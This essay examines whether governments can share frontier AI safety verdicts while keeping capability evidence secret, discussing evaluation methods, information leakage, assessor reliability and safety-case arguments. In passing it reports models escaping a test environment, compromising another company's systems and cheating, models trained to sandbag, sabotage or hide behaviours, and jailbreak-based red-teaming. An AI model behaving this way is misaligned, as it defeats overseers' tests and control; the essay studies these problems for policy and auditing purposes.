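# Whether frontier AI safety conclusions can be shared without revealing dangerous capabilities

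## Verdicts, evidence and what governments want to keep secret

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do at a given time, though the boundary is loose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader description "particularly capable general-purpose AI". A single model can debug software, summarize a contract and troubleshoot a virology protocol. This breadth worries governments because a model that helps a program's owner find security flaws can also help a thief find them.

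Several governments test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before the developer releases them. The body that runs the tests, called the assessor, reaches a verdict, which is a bare conclusion such as "below the danger threshold" or "safe to release with these safeguards". The supporting evidence is the scores, transcripts, test questions, methods and reasoning behind the verdict. The assessor's government may want other governments to act on the verdict but also want to keep the evidence secret, since it can show how capable the model is and how to misuse it. Whether the government can achieve both is disputed.

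### From test to verdict

An assessor measures both a model's capability level and its uplift. Capability level is how well the model performs a task of concern, such as finding software flaws. Uplift is the extra ability the model gives a person to cause harm, compared with the tools that person already has. A highly capable model may still provide little uplift. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder to which AI adds some rungs. Money, materials and laboratory access are also rungs, and a model cannot supply them.

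Real tests concern weapons and cyberattacks, but a harmless invented example can show how they work. Suppose a government considers soufflés dangerous and fears that a new model will teach novices to bake them. Before testing, its assessor sets a threshold, the capability level at which it will treat the model as dangerous and require more protection. The model reaches this threshold if it at least doubles the share of novices who can bake a soufflé that stays risen for five minutes. The assessor then works through the methods in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

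The evaluator starts with a question set because it takes few resources. The model answers 100 questions about egg whites and oven temperatures, and a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric written by pastry chefs. The model scores 83, but according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, a score of 83 out of 100 is compatible with anything from 74 to 89 on similar questions. A more demanding test gives the model tools and a long task to finish alone. In tests of hacking skills, the task is often to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden "flag".

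Experts, in this case chefs, then spend days in conversation with the model in an exercise called red teaming. Some take it through a fixed recipe step by step, and others start from an open goal, such as impressing eight dinner guests, and see how far the model can help them get. This gives more detail than a score but less coverage, since each scenario usually gets only one attempt.

A trial with human participants is slower still. The assessor recruits 120 novices, gives them all internet access, and gives half of them the model as well. Six of the 60 without the model produce a standing soufflé, compared with nine of the 60 with it. The model has multiplied the success rate by 1.5. The danger threshold was 2, so the assessor's verdict is that the model falls below it.

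All of these numbers depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. Testers can rewrite prompts, train the model further on the subject, connect it to other software or switch off its safeguards. If they make little effort, the model will seem weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute conceded in that early account that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated misuser could.

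Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so their trials use harmless proxies, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The results then depend heavily on the choice of proxy. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, AI did not significantly affect whether participants completed the multistage work. Two assessors could reach opposite verdicts in good faith if one ran only the writing test and the other only the laboratory test.

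A safety case is the standard way to argue from such results to a verdict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, evidence, an argument and a scope. For the soufflé model, the objective is to show that release will not cause a large increase in soufflés. The evidence is the score, the chefs' notes and the trial. The argument is the reasoning for applying a result from 120 novices in a test kitchen to the public. The scope limits the conclusion to novices using this version of the model.

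That case makes an inability claim, which is that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. If 30 of the 60 had succeeded, the developer would have needed a safeguards claim, which is that a capable model is safe because its protections (a filter that blocks baking questions, say) stop misuse. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case serves only as a rubber stamp. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the safety case behind it is sound.

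### What the evidence gives away

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A test report can create several such risks, and distinguishing them is useful because different people would exploit each one.

A rival state has the most use for the capability level. It can use scores on hacking tasks to judge how far another country's developers have got, which models are worth stealing and what sort of attack to prepare for. A competing developer gets a target to beat. A criminal learns which model to try. For this reason, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns against drawing attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. A government has a further motive for secrecy if its own agencies use the models. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation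 Gap* (2026) notes that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards in their diplomatic, intelligence and security work. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered a classified benchmarking process for cyber capability.

A criminal gains most from learning the uplift pathway, which is the particular set of steps or topics through which a model gives its help. If nearly all the extra soufflés came from novices who photographed their egg whites and asked the model when to stop beating, publishing that finding would tell other novices what to do. The real counterparts are transcripts of successful sessions and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. ISED likens full publication of jailbreak tests to giving the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". The Frontier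 Model Forum would share fully specified threat models only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and specific vulnerabilities only with a smaller group who need them to make decisions.

Governments also have legal reasons to classify pathways, because publishing a study of how AI could help with weapons could breach national security law or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. They may have sources to protect as well. The AI Security Institute points out that mapping paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about who might attack and how. A published pathway could therefore reveal what a government knows about its adversaries.

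Test material means the questions, answer keys and tasks. A competing developer, or the developer under test, could train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting text from the web, and the next score would measure memory instead of skill. Researchers call this data contamination, and ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion of a test set reduces the risk substantially. Models can also seek out the material without being told to. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A criminal could use an answer key to weapons questions as a manual. A rival state with the complete test set could see what the assessor fears and, from the gaps, what it has not thought to test.

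An assessor can prevent one of these leaks without preventing them all. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of disclosure, from yes-or-no attestations about internal tests, through details of method, to full transcripts, and says the risk of revealing hazardous detail lies mainly in the transcripts. Plenty of supporting evidence is much less hazardous. The soufflé assessor could reveal the number of novices and the design of the trial without mentioning egg whites, but revealing the success rates would also reveal the capability level.

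### Why accept another government's verdict

Recognition means that one government accepts another's assessment instead of doing its own. The government or body asked to do this, called the recipient, would agree mainly to save the time and resources that testing takes. The AI Security Institute's most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks. To do it well, the institute wants regular discussions with the developer's specialists and a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Few governments can expect that much time and access before a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will resist giving each national institute tailored access and going through repeated rounds of tests that yield the same evidence.

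Aviation regulators faced this problem decades ago. The US regulator, the FAA (1982), defended its agreements with other countries by arguing that, unless countries accepted one another's test results and certificates, manufacturers could have to repeat certification testing for each importing country. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* (2022), a paper South Africa submitted to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation body, quotes the rule that states must accept one another's airworthiness certificates, provided that the requirements behind them meet shared minimum standards. ICAO also audits how well each state applies its standards. South Africa complained that states still demand their own approvals despite the rule and the audits.

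### Is the verdict enough?

One view is that a recipient government can rely on a safety verdict without seeing the evidence, much as airline passengers do. Passengers need to know that a regulator has certified the aircraft, but hardly any ask for the fatigue tests or could interpret them. The government likewise needs a reason to trust the assessor, and it can find one in the assessor's independence, procedures and track record, which need not reveal anything about a particular model. Brundage and colleagues observe that many industries already work this way, with independent auditors who examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Sharing the evidence would also do damage, because each government that holds a copy is one more place from which it can leak. If a leak lets developers train on the test, the assessor's next verdict is less useful to everyone,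 including the recipient.

Brundage and colleagues accept the argument only in part. They want audit findings to state their conditions explicitly and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, and they would give regulators full reports in some cases. A government deciding whether to admit a model to its own market seems more like a regulator than a passenger.

The opposing view is that a government which sends only a verdict asks for trust without supplying proof, because a careful test and a careless one can produce the same verdict. In the soufflé trial, there were six successes in one group of 60 and nine in the other. Ordinary sampling error leaves the true ratio of success rates anywhere between roughly 0.6 and 4, so the trial could not rule out that the model doubles the success rate, which was the question it was meant to answer. A recipient could work this out in a few minutes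 from the numbers, but not from the verdict alone. A recipient with only the verdict also would not know the assessor's false-clear rate, the share of dangerous models that the assessor would wrongly pass.

People who work with these tests make similar complaints, mostly about what developers and evaluators tell the public. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, say transparency about what evaluators test and how they test it is crucial for trust. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that, except for benchmarks, developers' reports gave too little information to establish what the measured performance corresponded to. The AI Security Institute judged that the science was not yet mature enough to certify a system as safe through independent tests, which weakens the comparison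 with a certified aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a worse problem for the aircraft comparison. Under a 2011 agreement between the European Union and the United States, Europe's regulator, EASA, had become progressively less involved in projects that the FAA approved, as its director acknowledged in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted to the agency that MCAS, a flight-control function, was new or critical. One faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes. EASA then put around 20 experts on its own assessment for about 20 months (EASA, 2020). It required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA, but its operating rules differed on two points, including a temporary limit on using the autopilot for certain landings.

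A defender of bare verdicts could fairly reply that secrecy did not cause this, since EASA could request information from Boeing and the FAA, and did so after the crashes. But that defence depends on EASA's access to information, and the recipient of a classified AI verdict might have no files to request if something went wrong.

An assessor can provide evidence without publishing it. ISED would allow an assessor to share more with trusted bodies, including other governments, than with the public, and a confidential briefing might well satisfy a recipient. This is harder when the recipient is a rival, because the assessor's government would gladly share a verdict but never a capability level.

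The evidence includes theory on what a verdict alone can reveal and prove, analysis of which safety claims need capability data, and experiments on judging a result without access to its methods. Precedents include scientific results announced without their dangerous details and the nuclear record on reactor safety and weapons data. The practice of governments and AI developers in 2026 is also relevant.

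## How much a bare verdict reveals and how much it proves

When a government sends a verdict abroad, a rival will look for clues to the model's capability level, and the recipient will look for reassurance that the model is safe. Both learn something, and we can use probability theory to measure how much. The figures below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### What a rival learns

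A pass against a single threshold puts an upper bound on capability. In the soufflé trial, the threshold was double the novices' success rate, so a rival who knows the threshold and believes the verdict can conclude that the model raises the rate by a factor of less than 2. The trial measured a factor of 1.5, but the rival can't distinguish that from 1.0 or 1.9.

Information theorists measure what a message conveys in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. A more predictable answer conveys less. The standard formula is Shannon entropy, which Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, apply to leaks from computer systems:

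H = −Σ p log₂ p

An answer that the reader expected with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits. If the reader thought a pass was 70% likely, a pass conveys −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits. A fail, which is less expected, conveys −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.74 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.88 bits.

Adding thresholds reveals more about a model. Four thresholds sort models into five bands, and learning a model's band conveys at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when all five bands seemed equally likely beforehand. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can convey up to 6.66 bits, and a transcript of a successful session can contain thousands. Even a finer grade doesn't reveal the uplift pathway, which in the soufflé example is that novices should photograph their egg whites.

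The calculations so far support the view that a bare verdict is safe to share, but verdicts accumulate as developers release new models and assessors test them. Suppose an assessor tests a developer's best model against one threshold every quarter for two years, and capability never falls. Only nine patterns of verdicts are possible, because the developer either first crosses the threshold in one of the eight quarters or never does. The series therefore conveys at most 3.17 bits. With four thresholds, there are 495 possible patterns, and the maximum rises to 8.95 bits.

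Nine bits is still very little data, but these bits show when the developer reached each threshold, and so how fast it is progressing. If its models cross the first threshold in January, the second in October and the third the following April, a rival can see the gap shrink from nine months to six and guess when the fourth crossing will come.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises the same worry about a possible agreement between the United States and China to monitor the computing power used to train AI. A sequence of attestations might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to a rival who compares it with power consumption, satellite images and hiring. Daley adds that the monitored state must also consider what a rival could later infer from stored data with better tools.

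An assessor's government can make the curve less precise by using fewer thresholds or by releasing verdicts in batches, but late verdicts are less useful to a recipient who has to decide about a model now. Announcing only passes does not work well either, because if a government usually announces a pass within a month of a release, others will assume a fail after two months of silence.

### Why a few bits can matter

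Counting bits doesn't measure how useful the information is to a thief. Soares and colleagues work in a field that accounts for this with a "gain function", which describes what the attacker wants and what each guess about the secret would be worth. Suppose that stealing a model would cost a rival $10 million, and that the stolen copy would be worth $20 million if the model is above the danger threshold and nothing otherwise. At a 30% chance of being above it, the copy has an expected value of $6 million, so the rival leaves the model alone. A fail, which conveys 1.74 bits, raises the expected value to $20 million, and the rival goes ahead with the theft.

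Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, can even rise when an attacker learns something important. In an example that Soares and colleagues take from earlier work, an attacker believes that a secret has one value with probability 7/8 and each of two others with probability 1/16. An output then rules out the likely value. The remaining two are equally likely, so the attacker's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. A rival who was nearly sure that a model was weak, and then hears that it failed a danger test, is in the same position.

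A government that wants to know how much its verdicts reveal should therefore consider the most revealing verdict as well as the average. In a capability test, the most revealing verdict is usually a fail. Thieves learn from it which model to steal, and every other developer learns that the capability is within reach, which can be valuable knowledge in itself.

### What a pass proves

The recipient wants to know how likely it is that a model is dangerous given that it passed. Suppose that before hearing the verdict, the recipient put the chance of danger at 30%, and that the assessor correctly passes 95% of safe models. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

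P(dangerous given a pass) = (0.30 × f) ÷ (0.30 × f + 0.70 × 0.95)

where f is the false-clear rate. It is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models, of which 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The assessor passes 665 of the safe ones. The number of dangerous models it passes depends on how careful it is.

| False-clear rate | Dangerous models passed | All models passed | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
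|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (careful assessor) | 30 | 695 | 4.3% |
| 50% (careless assessor) | 150 | 815 | 18.4% |
| Unknown, even odds of each | 90 on average | 755 on average | 11.9% |

The bottom row applies to a recipient who has only the verdict. A careless assessor gives more passes, so a pass raises the chance that the assessor is careless from 50% to 54%. That is why the 11.9% is slightly above the midpoint of the other two results.

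A bare pass still has some value, since it lowers the recipient's estimate from 30% to 11.9%. But knowing which kind of assessor issued it would move the estimate to either 4.3% or 18.4%, and a government might well admit a model at 4.3% and refuse it at 18.4%.

By the same method, however, a model that fails has an 89% chance of being dangerous if the assessor is careful and an 81% chance if the assessor is careless, so a recipient can reasonably act on a bare fail from almost anyone and still ask for the evidence behind a pass.

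Statistics can't settle how low is low enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have reduced the doubt. Each number was a government's judgment, not a seismologist's, of how much doubt it would accept, and the negotiations did not produce a comprehensive ban.

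The more accurate a verdict is, the more it must leak. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) is about showing that a person, not a machine, wrote a text, but it includes a theorem that applies to any yes-or-no check. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a check with average error rate e must leak at least 1 − h(e) bits about which one is true, where h(e) is the entropy of a question whose answers have probabilities e and 1 − e. The careful assessor wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, an average of 7.5%, so its verdict must leak at least 0.62 bits about whether the model is dangerous. The careless assessor's verdict could leak as little as 0.15 bits.

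A verdict that proves more must also reveal more, but even a perfect yes-or-no test would reveal at most one bit. The recipient doesn't know the false-clear rate, which is how often the assessor clears dangerous models. This rate is a property of the assessor, so establishing it doesn't require disclosing anything about the model.

### Testing the assessor instead

One good argument for relying on verdicts alone is that the recipient could test the assessor. The recipient, or a body it trusts, could mix models known to be dangerous with harmless ones and give them to the assessor without saying which are which. The results would show how often the assessor misses danger, and the models it tests for its own government could stay secret.

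An assessor that catches every dangerous model in a set containing 59 of them has shown, with 95% confidence, that its false-clear rate is under 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the assessor would have a 95% chance of catching each one and a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or 4.8%, of catching them all. With 58 the chance would be 5.1%, so 58 is too few. At a false-clear rate of exactly 5%, a pass in the example above would leave a 2.2% chance that the model is dangerous.

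*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes 59 computer runs as a common standard in nuclear safety analysis for bounding a result with 95% probability and 95% confidence. It also gives 93 and 124 runs for the next two orders of the formula. An assessor would need 93 planted models if it missed one, and 124 if it missed two. Showing a false-clear rate under 1% at the same confidence would take 299 models and no misses.

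A recipient who only needs to tell the careful assessor from the careless one needs far fewer planted models. The careful assessor would catch five out of five 59% of the time, and the careless one 3% of the time. After five catches, a recipient who began with even odds would be 95% sure that the assessor was careful, and a pass would leave a 5.1% chance of danger instead of 11.9%. This calculation assumes that the assessor must have one of those two catch rates, which nobody would know in practice.

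Governments have run a scheme like this for decades in chemical weapons inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends test samples to national laboratories and grades their analyses. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests before it can handle real samples. In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories from 24 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran, and four of the laboratories were suspended. The OPCW circulates the grades. In 2023, Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Britain's Porton Down both got a B.

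OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* adds that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories work on a particular case, and that all of them work under strict confidentiality agreements. So governments that distrust one another rely on results from a network whose competence they can check, without knowing which laboratory did the analysis.

Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an assessor's accreditation. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body would be a natural owner for a set of planted models, but the set would be hard to make.

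### Why 59 dangerous models are hard to find

Nobody can yet plant a danger in an AI model as precisely as a chemist can add a known amount of a known compound to a soil sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort so far. It includes 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to them. Earlier work had produced only a handful of such models.

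The 56 models are close to 59 in number, but they are not independent tests because they cover only 14 behaviours, each planted in the same base model by four training recipes. If an assessor who finds one version of a behaviour always finds the other three, catching all 56 gives only as much evidence as catching 14 independent models, and the upper bound on the false-clear rate rises from about 5% to about 19%.

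Planted behaviours also vary in how clearly they show. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered AuditBench models built on a smaller base model by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour, and tested seven. If a model's planted behaviour barely shows, an assessor who passes it has not obviously made a mistake.

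How a model is trained also affects how hard its hidden behaviour is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues built an automated auditor that could make ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but in more than 80% of runs on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. An auditor may therefore score highly only because the test models were easy.

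These models also lack the dangerous capabilities that worry governments. To measure how often an assessor misses real help with a biological weapon, somebody would have to build dozens of models that give such help, protect them from theft and lend them to a foreign government. Harmless stand-ins are much safer, but the false-clear rate measured on them may differ from the rate for dangerous models.

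Blind trials of real assessors have been much smaller. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs before releases. The test used five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless. A human auditor with an automated assistant identified all five correctly within two hours. The assistant alone found only one saboteur, because its overall report left out incriminating examples that its summaries of individual transcripts had flagged. An assessor that wrongly clears 63% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide.

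Results were worse when the planted models did hide their capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute had one team train some models to underperform deliberately on tests (sandbagging) while another team tried to identify them. In the main game, the testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. When allowed to train the models further, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right. A trial like this needs harmless models because an assessor who failed every model would have a false-clear rate of zero. Taylor and colleagues say that ten planted models across their games and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate.

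The rate a trial produces will not stay accurate for long. The AuditBench models are now public, so an assessor could practise on them, and they derive from a base model much weaker than the systems governments now test. A more capable model might hide its abilities better. The assessor's tools change too. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs before they gave it the tool that raised the figure to 58.0%. In November 2026 Kane and colleagues reported a further method, which retrains a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters to see whether it picks up a bad behaviour suspiciously fast. It separated all seven of their AuditBench models from the unaltered original. An assessor's score may therefore be much too high or too low a year later. The OPCW tests its laboratories at least once a year in most cases, and an AI assessor would probably need testing more often.

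### An assessor with something to gain

Suppose somebody builds the set and keeps it fresh, and the assessor catches everything. The recipient then knows that the assessor can find dangerous models, but not that the assessor's government will always report them.

A government might pass a dangerous model because the developer wants to sell it abroad, because government agencies already use it, or because a fail would reveal to rivals what the model can do. If the recipient sees a 20% chance that the government would order a pass whatever the tests showed, then even with a 5% false-clear rate in honest work, the effective false-clear rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is then 9.7%, compared with 2.2% if the recipient had no such suspicion. Testing the assessor on more planted models would hardly help, since a government that means to cheat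 has every reason to assess those models honestly and lie about its own flagship.

This suspicion already exists between China and the United States. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, says that Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong adds that a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks, however sincere, does little to reassure Washington. Dong thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control went ahead without it. Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests, and wants verification to be continuous because a one-off certificate is not enough for models that change quickly and may behave differently under test.

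*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an earlier work by *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, argues that governments and companies need ways to show outsiders that their AI is not a significant danger to them. Otherwise each will suspect the others of cutting corners on safety and will do the same to keep up. The main difficulty, Brundage acknowledges, is that sharing the information needed to show this may compromise security or intellectual property. One proposed remedy, which is close to a bare verdict, is for neutral third-party auditors to attest that certain claims are true without sharing all the evidence. Another is for rivals to share information a little at a time, with each step depending on what the other side has just shared.

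A neutral auditor strengthens the case for a bare verdict because it has no flagship to protect, which lowers the 20% chance that a pass was ordered. But the auditor needs access to the model to test it, and a government that will not show a rival its capability data may not want to show a neutral party either.

The alternative is to penalise lying. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a credible signal as a pledge or action for which a government will suffer political, reputational or financial losses if it fails to follow through. A bare verdict carries no such penalty, so a government loses no more by issuing a false pass than a true one. If other governments had a 10% chance of discovering a false pass, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the gain from lying to deter it. With a 50% chance, the penalty would only have to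 exceed twice the gain.

Brundage's proposal for worldwide rewards to whistleblowers could raise that chance of discovery. It would cover, for example, a laboratory that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors, which practice on planted models would not expose. Brundage also wants high-profile pilots and points to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether underground nuclear explosions could be detected. Brundage and Werner (2025) return to that precedent in *America First Meets Safety First* and suggest that the United States and China would probably verify their commitments by tracking computing power. Computing power is easier to observe than a capability level, but a recipient cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is safe.

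*Frontier AI Auditing*, a later paper by Brundage and colleagues, grades audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor with a few weeks and limited access can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, but will miss those that take sophisticated elicitation and cannot detect intentional concealment. The highest level is meant to hold up even against well-resourced cheating, and Brundage and colleagues think that checking cooperation between the United States and China may require it. They judged it infeasible in January 2026 and thought it might be ready in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. An assessor could report the assurance level alongside a verdict without disclosing any scores, and the recipient would at least know which failures to worry about.

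Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that technology can remove the need to trust the assessor. Hardware can already run an agreed program on private data and show an outsider that the result is genuine without revealing the data. The test questions can stay hidden too. Harack thinks current versions are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined US or Chinese effort to break them. A stronger version would prevent a government from reporting a pass that never happened. The recipient would still have to judge whether the agreed test could detect a dangerous model.

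## Which safety claims can be stated without capability data

Besides capability tests, a developer or government arguing that a model is safe can cite the filters around the model, its behavior, the security of the servers that hold it, or the developer's rules for handling problems. These arguments need different evidence, some of which reveals much less about the model's capabilities.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four groups: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. The first two closely match the inability and safeguards claims in the soufflé example, though control measures such as monitoring can also restrain the AI system itself. A trustworthiness argument is that a system could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't, and a deference argument is that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. Clymer and colleagues expected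 developers to move from the earlier groups to the later ones as models became more powerful.

Later work has mostly adapted this scheme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses two kinds of safety case for misuse, one based on inability and one based on control through safeguards once a model has dangerous capabilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) keeps inability, control and alignment as three levels. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and divided claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based, but they expect real safety cases to mix these categories. Mixing makes it harder to keep capability data secret, because a claim that seems not to need the data often depends on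 another claim that does.

### Inability claims

Even saying only that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe reveals a limit on what it can do, and proving it requires revealing much more. Experts list the ways somebody could cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted model, and design proxy tasks that a model would have to complete before it could help with any of them. They then show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training to make it succeed. Clymer and colleagues add that the experts must show that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, and that real misusers won't find much better ways to bring it out.

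An assessor can share much of a safety finding without giving a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives an invented example in which a developer registers a threshold of 60% before a laboratory troubleshooting test. That is the level of a science undergraduate, and a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. If the developer then announces only that the model scored below 60%, neither a rival nor the recipient can tell whether it scored 20% or 59%. The difference matters to the recipient because slightly better elicitation might push a 59% over the threshold. The developer could also register a safety margin, but this would tell the rival a little more.

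The recipient also needs to know exactly how the assessor ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes results from two versions of a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later used a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The claim that o3 was no more capable than its predecessor would have held only on the first version. Disclosing which version the assessor used would have given a rival almost no useful information.

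Leaving out a comparison can likewise hurt the recipient more than the rival. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A rival with its own virologists could have looked up the same papers, but a smaller government might not have known it needed to.

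### Safeguards claims

A developer who claims that safeguards keep a model safe has already conceded that the model is capable of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such a claim for an imaginary developer. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer then adds the time lost to account bans, which a separate team tests. A calculation called an uplift model combines these hours with estimates of how long novices would persist and how much the unprotected model would help them.

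Some of this evidence is hazardous to share. The requests amount to a list of ways the model could help someone cause harm, and a transcript of a successful evasion is a working jailbreak until the developer fixes the flaw. The number of hours an evasion takes is safer to publish. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer, so the results show how much of the model's help gets through but not how good that help is. If the filter on the soufflé model typically holds people off for 60 hours, publishing that number doesn't reveal how to make a soufflé. It might also discourage some people from trying to get past the filter, though a figure of two hours would encourage them.

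The recipient still can't tell whether 60 hours is enough. Evading the filter is worth the trouble if the model saves a novice 400 hours of work, but not if it saves 40. The assessor could avoid this problem by assuming that the model is as good as a human expert. If the safeguards would keep the risk low even then, the recipient doesn't need to know how good the model actually is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* supports a similar shortcut from earlier work, which is to assume that an AI is misaligned (has goals its developer did not intend) instead of trying to prove that it isn't. The drawback of assuming expert-level capability is that a developer with a mediocre model would have to pay for protections designed for a better one.

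Even then, the imaginary developer still has to show one thing about the assistant's capabilities. This is an inability claim, that the assistant can't cause this kind of harm except by helping novices along the one pathway the developer studied.

### Claims about a model's tendencies

A trustworthiness claim is about what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so it might seem not to need capability data. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim partly of this kind. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6.

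For the later report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that publishing them would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The passages had little influence on METR's own conclusions. This is good evidence that a developer can make a public argument about a model's tendencies while keeping some details secret. But METR also privately asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers changed its assessment. One answer led METR to downgrade a concern about training incentives from significant to minor.

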